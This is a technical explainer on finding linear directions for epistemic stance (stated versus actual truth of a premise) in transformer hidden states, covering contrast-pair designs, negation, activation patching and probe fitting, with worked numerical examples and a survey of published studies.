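# Linear representations of epistemic stance in transformer hidden states at the decision token

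## Hidden states, directions and the meaning of epistemic stance

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each word or part of a word in its input, and revises that vector many times before producing an answer. Simple arithmetic on these vectors recovers many properties of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a film review. Since 2022, researchers have studied how well the same arithmetic can recover epistemic stance, which is whether a model treats a proposition in context as true, false or merely supposed.

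One way to look for stance is to compare two prompts that differ in a single respect:

> The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct. Answering "When are days shortest in New York?" with "December" is

> The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect. Answering "When are days shortest in New York?" with "December" is

The model continues each prompt with "correct" or "incorrect". The example shortens one that Schouten, Bloem and colleagues built for *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) from a collection of school science questions and the premises that support their answers. Two such prompts form a contrast pair. They differ in the stated truth of the premise, which is the label "correct" or "incorrect" that the prompt attaches to it. The actual truth of the premise is the same in both, since December is a winter month in New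 York.

### From a prompt to a hidden state

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture for language models, every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

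Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole process into one line:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state (also called an activation) at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ is the output of the feed-forward network. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, in which information added by one layer persists until another layer removes it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through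 which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. So if the label on the New York premise influences the verdict at the end of the prompt, hidden states somewhere in between must carry a trace of that label, though the architecture doesn't guarantee that the trace has a simple form.

Attention in these models is causal, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. At position $i$, the attention mechanism computes a weight for every position up to $i$, takes a weighted sum of transformed hidden states from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

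For the New York pair this has a useful consequence. The two prompts are identical up to the label, so their hidden states before the label are identical too, at every layer. The difference enters at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and can spread only forwards. Both prompts end in the same token, "is", with the same starting vector. What distinguishes the two hidden states there has come through attention, either directly from the label or from a position in between that had already drawn on it. (Some models split "incorrect" into two tokens, which also shifts everything after it by one place.)

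The last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. For that reason *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. It is also the position from which the model produces the first token of its answer, hence the name decision token. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If "correct" and "incorrect" are single tokens with vectors $w_c$ and $w_i$, then

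$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} = h \cdot (w_c - w_i)$$

where $h$ is the normalised hidden state after the last layer. Some studies write the verdict into the prompt themselves and take the hidden state at that word, the answer token. A hidden state there belongs to a verdict that the experimenter chose, which the model might never have given.

### What it means for a property to be a direction

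A hidden state $h$ is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, that represents a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a vector $u$ of length one. The projection of $h$ onto $u$ measures how far $h$ lies along that direction. It equals the dot product $h \cdot u$, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

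Suppose hidden states had only three entries, and the decision token had the state (2, 1, −1) after the "correct" prompt and (−1, 1, −1) after the "incorrect" one. Their projections along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) are 2.0 and 0.2. The difference vector, the first state minus the second, is (3, 0, 0), and its projection along the same direction is 1.8, the difference between the two projections. Both states project to −1 along (0, 0, 1), so changing the label doesn't change that projection. In this context, a property is a direction if projections onto one fixed vector sort hidden states by that property across many different texts.

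*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that models encode features as linear subspaces, the simplest of which is a single direction. It traces the hypothesis to a 2013 observation about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The difference between a capital and its country therefore behaves like a direction that also applies to other countries.

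A linear probe turns the idea into a measurement. It is a classifier that scores a hidden state by its dot product with one learned vector $\theta$, usually followed by a function $\sigma$ that squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit $\theta$ and the constant $b$, usually by logistic regression, on hidden states with known labels, such as those from sentences known to be true or false. They then test the probe on sentences not used for fitting. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other, which gives the mean-difference direction.

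A probe's high accuracy on new sentences shows that hidden states and labels are correlated, but as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it is not evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. A probe can also learn the task from its training examples instead of finding something the model had already computed, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on randomised labels.

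It is less obvious why training on text should produce a direction for truth than one for sentiment. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which is that false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles with factuality labels, about 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were distributed at random. A network that detects an early falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the text slightly better.

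To test whether this pressure is enough, they trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences of subject, attribute, subject, attribute, in which the two attributes were either both correct or both random. The network memorised the correct pairings within a few steps. With longer training, the hidden states of true and false sequences became linearly separable. In this setup, "true" means only "frequent in the training data for that subject", so a direction that arose this way would track agreement with the training text rather than truth itself.

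### Changing a hidden state

When a probe shows only a correlation, researchers can test for a causal effect by changing a hidden state partway through the computation, running the remaining layers, and observing what changes downstream.

The simplest intervention adds a vector. At a chosen layer and position, the experimenter replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If $u$ encodes the stated truth of a premise, then pushing the "incorrect" version of the New York prompt along $u$ should move the verdict towards the one that the "correct" version produces. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with plain factual statements. They took a mean-difference direction from sentences about cities and added it to the hidden states at the end of false sentences about Spanish vocabulary, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. On a scale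 where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labels false sentences TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, the push scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, even though the direction came from sentences on a different topic.

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, instead of adding a constructed vector to it. The experimenter runs the "correct" prompt, stores the hidden state at some layer and position, then runs the "incorrect" prompt with the stored state substituted for its own. If the verdict changes, it depends on something in that state. Marks and Tegmark used patching to find which positions contain information about truth, by swapping states between a prompt that places Chicago in Canada and one that places Toronto there.

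A whole hidden state carries much besides the property of interest, so a successful patch shows where the information is but not which part of the state carries it. A narrower patch exchanges only the component along one direction $u$, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)u + (h' \cdot u)u$, where $h'$ comes from the other run. The layer also matters. Patching the decision token after the last layer always reproduces the other prompt's answer, because only the conversion into probabilities remains, so the result is not evidence about stance.

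Both interventions can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Ferrando and colleagues raise this concern about patches made of zeros or random noise, and a large enough $\alpha$ carries the same risk.

### Four things that stance can cover

"How the model takes the premise" can mean at least four things: what the text states, what the model itself assesses to be true, what a person in the text believes, and what the model is about to answer. In the "correct" version of the New York prompt, the first, second and fourth agree and the third does not arise, so they are easy to confuse. Small changes to the prompt can make them differ. The table applies to a model that learned the seasons of New York in training. Its last column gives expected answers, not measured ones.

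| Wording around the premise | What the text states | The model's own assessment | A person's belief | Answer to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct. | true | true | none | "correct" |
| The statement is incorrect. | false | true | none | either one |
| Suppose that the statement is incorrect. | nothing; falsity is only supposed | true | none | "incorrect", if the answer stays within the supposition |
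| Anna believes that the statement is incorrect. | nothing about the premise, only about Anna | true | false | "correct" |
| Today is opposite day, so give the opposite of every real answer. The statement is correct. | true | true | none | "incorrect" |

The experimenter fully controls only what the text states. How a model should handle a true premise labelled false is debatable, and Schouten and colleagues describe two policies. Under the first, the model treats the label as correct. The label "incorrect" then removes or reverses a reason for answering "December", so the probability of that answer should not rise above its level without any premise. Under the second, the model relies on its own evaluation of the premise and disregards the label, so both versions of the prompt should lead to the same probability. They score departures from each policy separately, and no model that responds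 to the premise at all can score perfectly on both. Neither policy is clearly right, since a reader who trusts the author would follow the first, while someone marking homework would follow the second.

Evidence about the model's own assessment must come from outside the pair, for instance from asking about New York's seasons with no premise in the prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy, checks whether answers stay consistent across several related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often. The paper treats this as support for studying beliefs in language models, while acknowledging that whether models can be said to have beliefs is still disputed.

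Anna's case has a counterpart in experiments. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify and inserted a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", choosing her opinion at random. They then applied several methods that search hidden states for a truth-like direction without using labels. The resulting classifiers predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The hidden states contained both. Reviews formed two large clusters by Alice's opinion and smaller groups by sentiment within each, and the methods found the more prominent split. The prompt emphasized Alice, introducing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and with an instruction-tuned model the result was as clear only when her view was repeated several times. Even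 so, a direction found in text that mentions people may track one person's opinion. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others in which linear probes recovered both the main character's belief and the true state of affairs in short stories, so one model can represent both.

The answer a model is about to give is the hardest to separate from the rest, because training normally rewards a model for answering truthfully. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used an opposite-day prompt to separate the answer from the truth. They first fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", taking the hidden state at a supplied "Yes" or "No". With no other context, the direction separated right answers from wrong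 ones cleanly. After an announcement of opposite day and two worked examples, factually wrong answers lay further along the "factual" direction than right ones. Their explanation is that the direction tracked something closer to which reply counts as right behaviour.

They then refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data, which gave a direction that stayed stable under that prompt. The new direction still reversed for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" over a role-played conversation about machine consciousness, while basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. A science fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. This is relevant to the "Suppose that" row of the table, because text marked as fiction seems to shift hidden states less than text the model continues in its own role.

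Changing one word in the New York pair changes whether the statement is true, as well as the prompt's surface framing (its words and grammar). It may also change the answer that follows. A difference vector at the decision token could reflect any one of these changes or a mix of them.

Researchers first looked for such directions in the hope of finding what models know, as distinct from what they say. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and searched, without labels, for a direction that gave the two versions opposite truth values. This direction classified answers correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4%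 to 70.9%, but the direction's accuracy stayed at about 83%. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes with labels, Li and colleagues shifted hidden states along a truth direction to make answers more accurate, and Marks and Tegmark found directions that separated true from false sentences across unrelated topics. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they had detected something that only correlates with truth. Most of this work used isolated sentences, with no surrounding text declaring anything true or false. It left open what a truth direction tracks when the prompt labels the premise true or false, which Schouten and colleagues designed their labelled premises to test.

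## Prompt pairs that differ only in whether a premise is called true

The two prompts in a contrast pair match token for token except in the label that marks the premise as true or false, and the experimenter compares their hidden states at the same position and layer. Burns and colleagues also used the term "contrast pair" for their "Yes" and "No" pairs, which vary the answer instead of whether the premise is called true.

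### What subtraction removes

If an experimenter compared prompts that call geography premises "correct" with prompts that call chemistry premises "incorrect", the hidden states would differ mostly because of the subject matter. Using the same premise in both prompts of a pair removes that difference exactly.

Let $s$ be +1 when the prompt calls the premise correct and −1 when it calls it incorrect. Let $a_i$ be +1 when premise $i$ is actually true and −1 when it is false. The hidden state at the decision token is then a sum of seven terms:

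$$h_i(s) = b + m_i + a_i g + s\,u + \ell_s + s\,a_i v + s\,r_i$$

| Term | What it stands for | What remains after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | the template | nothing |
| $m_i$ | the topic of premise $i$ | nothing |
| $a_i g$ | the actual truth of the premise | nothing |
| $s\,u$ | its stated truth | $2u$ |
| $\ell_s$ | the label word itself | $\ell_+ - \ell_-$ |
| $s\,a_i v$ | whether the label matches the facts | $2a_i v$ |
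| $s\,r_i$ | any effect of the label peculiar to this premise | $2r_i$ |

The difference vector is therefore

$$d_i = h_i(+1) - h_i(-1) = 2u + (\ell_+ - \ell_-) + 2a_i v + 2r_i$$

The sum can describe any model, because $r_i$ can include whatever the other terms leave out. The size of each term differs between models. Averaging over many premises, half of them true, cancels the $v$ term and leaves little of $r_i$, because $r_i$ varies from premise to premise.

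The average still contains $2u + (\ell_+ - \ell_-)$, and adding more premises doesn't separate the two terms. Every prompt that calls its premise false contains the word "incorrect", and no other prompt does, so a direction for "the text rejects this premise" and a direction for "the word 'incorrect' occurred earlier" would produce the same data. Reading the hidden state at the final "is" doesn't help, because attention can copy the label's identity to that position. Centring the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts separately removes the word term, but it also removes $u$. Only prompts in which vocabulary and stated truth vary independently can separate the two.

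### Crossing stated truth with actual truth

Adding a second false premise, "July is during the winter for New York", makes the pair a two-by-two design. The question and the proposed answer, "December", stay the same. The scores below are invented projections onto a fixed direction.

| | Called correct | Called incorrect | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premise (December) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
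| False premise (July) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Three comparisons summarise the four cells, each of them the average of two cells minus the average of the other two:

- Stated truth: (3.0 + 1.4)/2 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 1.8
- Actual truth: (3.0 + 0.6)/2 − (1.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.0
- Interaction: (3.0 + 0.2)/2 − (0.6 + 1.4)/2 = 0.6

The interaction compares the cells where the label matches the facts with those where it doesn't. Each sense of stance predicts a different pattern.

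| What the direction tracks | True, "correct" | True, "incorrect" | False, "correct" | False, "incorrect" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the text states about the premise | high | low | high | low | stated truth |
| The model's assessment of the premise | high | high | low | low | actual truth |
| The model's assessment of the whole labelled sentence | high | low | low | high | interaction |
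| The verdict to come, if the model accepts the label | high | low | low | high | interaction |
| The verdict to come, if the model ignores the label | high | high | high | high | none |

The fourth row follows from the question, since "December" would be the wrong answer if July really fell in New York's winter. Changing the proposed answer to "July" reverses this row but does not change the third, so varying the answer as a third factor can distinguish the two rows. A person's belief also requires another factor, because in "Anna believes that the statement is incorrect", Anna's view of the premise matches the label and produces the pattern in the first row.

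The pattern in the second row cancels within a pair, as the term $a_i g$ did, so the experimenter can find such a direction only by comparing true premises with false ones.

Pairs built only from true premises mix two effects. In the example, their average difference is 2.4, of which 1.8 comes from stated truth and 0.6 from the match between label and fact. The science premises that Schouten and colleagues labelled are all true, so they mix the effects in this way. Adding false premises separates the two effects, though the 1.8 still includes any effect of the word "incorrect" itself. The interaction between label and fact is less vulnerable to such word effects, because they cancel if the word contributes the same amount to every prompt containing it. An interaction shows that the hidden state combines the label with the content of the premise, but it could still reflect surprise at a label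 that contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Four ways to mark a premise false

An experimenter can mark a premise false without using the word "incorrect", but each alternative changes something else.

| Method | Example | Token count | Presuppositions | Polarity signal | Actual truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the quoted sentence | The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect. | same, if both labels are single tokens | left open | none in the premise; "incorrect" has a negative prefix | premise unchanged |
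| Inserting "not" | December is not during the winter for New York. | usually one more | kept | yes | the asserted sentence becomes false |
| Swapping a content word | July is during the winter for New York. | same, if the words match in length | usually kept | none | the asserted sentence becomes false |
| Denial by a source | The almanac denies that December is during the winter for New York. | same, if "confirms" and "denies" match in length | may fall to the source | none in the premise; "denies" is a negative verb | premise unchanged |

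Schouten and colleagues prefer a verdict to "not" because of the difference shown in the presuppositions column. Some of their premises describe pictures, for instance "Four children are playing in some water." The version with "not" still presupposes that there are four children and rejects only what they are doing. A verdict of "incorrect" leaves open which part is wrong, since there might be three children. With "not", the two prompts still agree on part of the premise, so the difference vector misses any response to that part.

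In a prompt where an almanac denies the premise, the premise's wording is unchanged, but the text gives only the almanac's position, which a reader may distrust. Farquhar and colleagues found directions that followed the opinion of a character named Alice instead of the sentiment of a review. Similarly, a difference produced by "denies" could reflect the almanac's position without reflecting whether the model treats the premise as true.

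Swapping a word changes whether a sentence is true but not whether it is called true, because both versions are plain assertions. Swaps have the advantage over verdicts that their vocabulary can be balanced. "Star" makes a sentence about the Sun true and one about Mars false, and "planet" does the reverse, so the effects of the two words cancel on average. In a simple verdict, "incorrect" always marks the premise as false, so its effect can't be cancelled this way.

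### What "not" does to a truth direction

The older probes that failed on sentences with "not" prompted Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, to fit a sum much like the one above. They took sentences on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and added a version of each with "not". They read the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B at the final full stop after layer 12 and approximated them as

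$$\hat h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for one topic and one polarity, $\tau$ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ are fitted by least squares. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. On topics left out of the fitting, $t_G$ classified both kinds of sentence accurately, while $t_P$ misclassified almost every negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds a mixture of the two directions, which explains why it fails on negated sentences.

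The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of a sentence with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true and negated, so $\tau p = -1$, which is the truth value of "Paris is in Japan". In the two-by-two design, $t_P$ is therefore the effect of the core claim's actual truth, and $t_G$ is the interaction between that truth and negation. If a verdict acts on a premise as "not" acts on a sentence, subtracting within a contrast pair removes $t_P$ and keeps $t_G$, with a sign that depends on whether the premise is true. This reading fits less well with the finding that true and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along $t_G$ but not $t_P$, although they also have a core claim.

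Averaging within each topic and polarity puts the signal that a sentence contains "not" into $\mu$, so neither vector is merely that signal. Bürger and colleagues learned the signal separately, as a polarity direction pointing from negated to affirmative sentences, and used it to adjust their classifier's threshold.

They looked at one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false sentence scores higher than every true one. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. Their AUC on the negated versions was close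 to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and became high in the middle layers.

Over the same layers, the larger share of the truth-related variance shifted from $t_P$ to $t_G$. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of it and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about a third, and after that $t_G$ explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model. They interpret the early probes as capturing polarity, but the numbers also fit a network that first represents whether Paris and France belong together and applies "not" some layers later.

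The earlier failures therefore had several possible causes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesized that transfer to negated sentences depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and the layer evidently matters too. Failed transfer also does not rule out a general direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the training data may not have revealed it. This happened with affirmative sentences, where $t_G$ was present but mixed with $t_P$.

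### Swapping a word in small models

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, avoided the problem by leaving "not" out of the main experiment. Each pair swaps one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The study uses 45 pairs of common facts and 250 from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with false alternatives. Vicidomini left out negation because it adds the polarity signal, because it lengthens the sentence and so shifts later positions, and because negated sentences can be tested in a separate experiment.

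The method stacks the difference vectors into a matrix and finds the single direction that accounts for the largest share of their combined squared length. Reversing the order of subtraction within a pair flips the sign of one row but doesn't change this direction, so the calculation requires only that the two sentences differ in truth, without a label for which one is true. Labels are used afterwards to decide which end of the direction counts as "true" and to score the result on held-out pairs.

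These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, at its best layer:

| Pairs | AUC, single direction | AUC, full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

With the true and false labels shuffled within pairs, the same procedure on the common facts averaged 0.588, so choosing the best layer explains only a little of the 0.938. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. On the mixed material, the full probe scored only slightly lower than on CounterFact alone, while the single direction scored 0.154 lower. A linear probe could still recover the information, but it no longer lay along one direction. In the notation above, the terms $r_i$ were large, and one average direction described the individual pairs poorly.

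Every sentence ends in a full stop, and Vicidomini reads the hidden state there. Without the full stop, the last token would be "star" in one sentence and "planet" in the other. Vicidomini tested that version on six models and found an average AUC of 0.534 before the first layer, where a truth signal should give exactly 0.5. The average gap between the single direction and the full probe also fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the identity of the final word now dominated the difference. Vicidomini concludes that the full stop keeps the word's identity out of the difference, but it keeps out only the word's starting vector, and attention can still bring the identity in later.

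Attention carries much of the signal. In all 14 models tested, the attention output at the best layer separated true from false better than the feed-forward output did. On CounterFact, the single direction scored between 0.616 and 0.876 across these models, which all have at most about three billion parameters.

The separate experiment with "not" used true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated sentences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The false-to-true directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415, so they were more than 90 degrees apart. In the equation of Bürger and colleagues, these directions are $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, and their dot product is $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. Because the dot product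 was negative, $t_P$ was the longer vector, so the truth of the claim without "not" affected the hidden state more than the truth of the whole sentence did.

That also explains Vicidomini's result from running the label-free method on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The method returned a direction that had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. It finds the largest difference, whether or not that difference corresponds to the truth of the sentence.

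### Replacing "not" with a meaningless string

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on contrasts responds to what "not" means or to an extra word in the sentence. It applies Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, to pairs of one harmful and one safe statement about social groups. One set of 625 pairs differs only by "not", which appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so it is a poor clue to which is which. A second set of 622 pairs mixes negated pairs with rephrased ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" against "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A control set replaces each "not" with the string "ttt".

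Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", which gives four probe scores per pair. Write $A_Y$ and $A_N$ for the safe statement and $B_Y$ and $B_N$ for the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat accepting one statement like rejecting the other, so $A_Y$ should be close to $B_N$ and $A_N$ close to $B_Y$. Two measures check this:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_Y - B_N)^2 + (A_N - B_Y)^2\right]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(A_Y - B_Y)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(B_N - A_N)$$

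$$CI = A_Y B_Y + A_N B_N$$

Polar consistency (PC) is close to zero when the scores mirror each other and negative when "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences. The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, if $A_Y = 0.92$, $A_N = 0.08$, $B_Y = 0.11$ and $B_N = 0.89$, PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17.

The experiment covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, the two kinds of wording differed on average by 0.030 in PC and 0.073 in CI. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes respond to meaningful polarity rather than surface patterns. The control rules out the possibility that any extra string in that place would have the same effect. But "ttt" removes both the word "not" and its meaning, so the control can't show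 which of the two the probes respond to. The balance of "not" across safe and harmful statements is stronger evidence against a purely lexical explanation.

The comparison also excludes layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with less than 62.5% accuracy. About half the layers in the larger models and 19% in the smaller models met that threshold. Even among layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median CI in the larger models was 0.410. A probe that output 0.5 for every statement would have a CI of 0.5 and a PC of zero, so the typical scores were weak or contradictory for many of the pairs.

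## Measuring the difference at the decision token

The decision token is the final "is" of the New York prompt. The model computes its verdict from the hidden state at this token, so if a label affects the verdict, the two prompts' hidden states must differ there by the last layer. Three other positions are easy to confuse with the decision token.

| Position | Token in the New York prompt | What its hidden state can draw on |
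|---|---|---|
| Last token of the premise | "York" | the premise, but not its label |
| Full stop after the label | "." | the premise and its label |
| Decision token | "is" | the whole prompt |
| Answer token | "correct" or "incorrect", added by the experimenter | the whole prompt and a verdict |

The difference vector is exactly zero at "York". At the full stop, it can show that the model encoded the label, but the question hasn't appeared yet.

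Published studies read at several of these positions:

- **The full stop after a statement.** Marks and Tegmark read here, as did Bürger and colleagues and Vicidomini. Nothing in their texts asks for a verdict.
- **The last token before the answer.** Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, recorded Llama-3.3-70B at this point. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the model's preference between "true" and "false" directly after the word "Answer:".
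- **A supplied answer.** Schouten and colleagues trained their probes on answer tokens, and Burns and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues also supplied the answer first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated its truthfulness directions at the last token of the answer, although its interventions began at the last token of the prompt.

Poulis and colleagues chose the final token because it has access to the whole input. A full stop or a supplied "Yes" at the end of the input has the same access, so hidden states described as read at "the final token" may have been read after the answer was given.

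### How the information gets there

A 2023 patching experiment by Marks and Tegmark shows which positions affect the model's answer. They swapped hidden states between the Chicago and Toronto prompts and recorded how far each swap moved the model's preference from FALSE towards TRUE. Each prompt gave two labelled examples, then the statement, and ended with "This statement is:".

In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The first was over the name of the city, and the second was over the last word and full stop of the statement. The third encoded the coming verdict, since applying the model's output vectors to it gave "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top tokens. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the second group stores the statement's truth value, so they read the full stop, at layer 15. At the word before it, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word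 itself, a problem Vicidomini also met. The 70-billion-parameter model stored information at the full stop for cities but not for Spanish vocabulary. An experimenter who reads only the full stop could therefore miss the information, which is one reason to use methods that pool many tokens.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows when such information moves. Tuomi ran Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", patched states from the cold-dog run into the hot-dog run, and measured the probability of a food-related next word. Without patching, this probability was 0.16.

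| Patched position | Layer 2 | Middle layer | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.00 | 0.02 (layer 8) | 0.13 |
| "was" | 0.16 | 0.06 (layer 12) | 0.00 |

In early layers, the meaning "food" depends on the state at "dog". By layer 20, attention has copied that meaning to "was", and changing the state at "dog" makes little difference. This is one phrase in one small model, but the same reasoning applies to a labelled premise. If the difference vector at the decision token is uninformative in early layers, attention may not yet have copied the label's information to that token.

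### From paired states to a direction

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Run both prompts of every contrast pair and record the hidden state at the decision token after each layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the "incorrect" state from the "correct" state of the same pair.
3. Average these difference vectors over the pairs reserved for fitting.
4. Divide the average by its length.
5. Choose the layer whose direction works best on a second set of pairs.
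6. Score a third set of pairs, which played no part in fitting or in choosing the layer.

With $n$ fitting pairs and the notation $h_i^l(+1)$ and $h_i^l(-1)$ for the two states of pair $i$ after layer $l$, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\bar d^{\,l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_i^l(+1) - h_i^l(-1)\right], \qquad u^l = \frac{\bar d^{\,l}}{\lVert \bar d^{\,l} \rVert}$$

Every premise appears once with each label, so $\bar d^{\,l}$ is also the average "correct" state minus the average "incorrect" state. It is the mean-difference direction for stated truth. Here is the calculation for three pairs with three-entry states:

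| Pair | Called correct | Called incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 4) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 3) | (−1, 2, −2) | (2, −3, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 5, 2) | (0, 3, −1) | (3, 2, 3) |
| Average | (3, 2, 3) | (0, 2, −1) | (3, 0, 4) |

The average difference has length 5, so $u$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The second entry changes in every pair, but the changes average to zero. The point halfway between the two class averages is (1.5, 2, 1), whose projection onto $u$ is 1.7. All three "correct" states project above 1.7 and all three "incorrect" states below it.

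Suppose a new pair has states (6, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0), with projections 4.4 and 2.4. The "correct" prompt scores higher, so the direction ranks the pair properly. But both projections exceed the threshold of 1.7, so a classifier applied to each prompt separately would label both "correct". Something about this premise, perhaps its topic, raises both scores. Accuracy within pairs is therefore an easier test than accuracy on single prompts, and a study should state which one it reports.

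Logistic regression on the same difference vectors looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-\theta\cdot d_i}\right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is small when every difference has a large positive projection onto $\theta$, and the last term keeps $\theta$ short. The formula has no constant $b$ because every difference runs from "incorrect" to "correct", so a classifier with a constant could classify them all correctly without using the hidden states. Schouten and colleagues also omitted the constant, though their pairs differed in the supplied verdict.

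Logistic regression and the mean difference can give quite different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the unrelated property, because the tilt widens the gap between the classes. The mean difference still points along the truth direction if the unrelated property is equally common in both classes. The tilted direction may classify better, but it is a poorer estimate of the truth direction.

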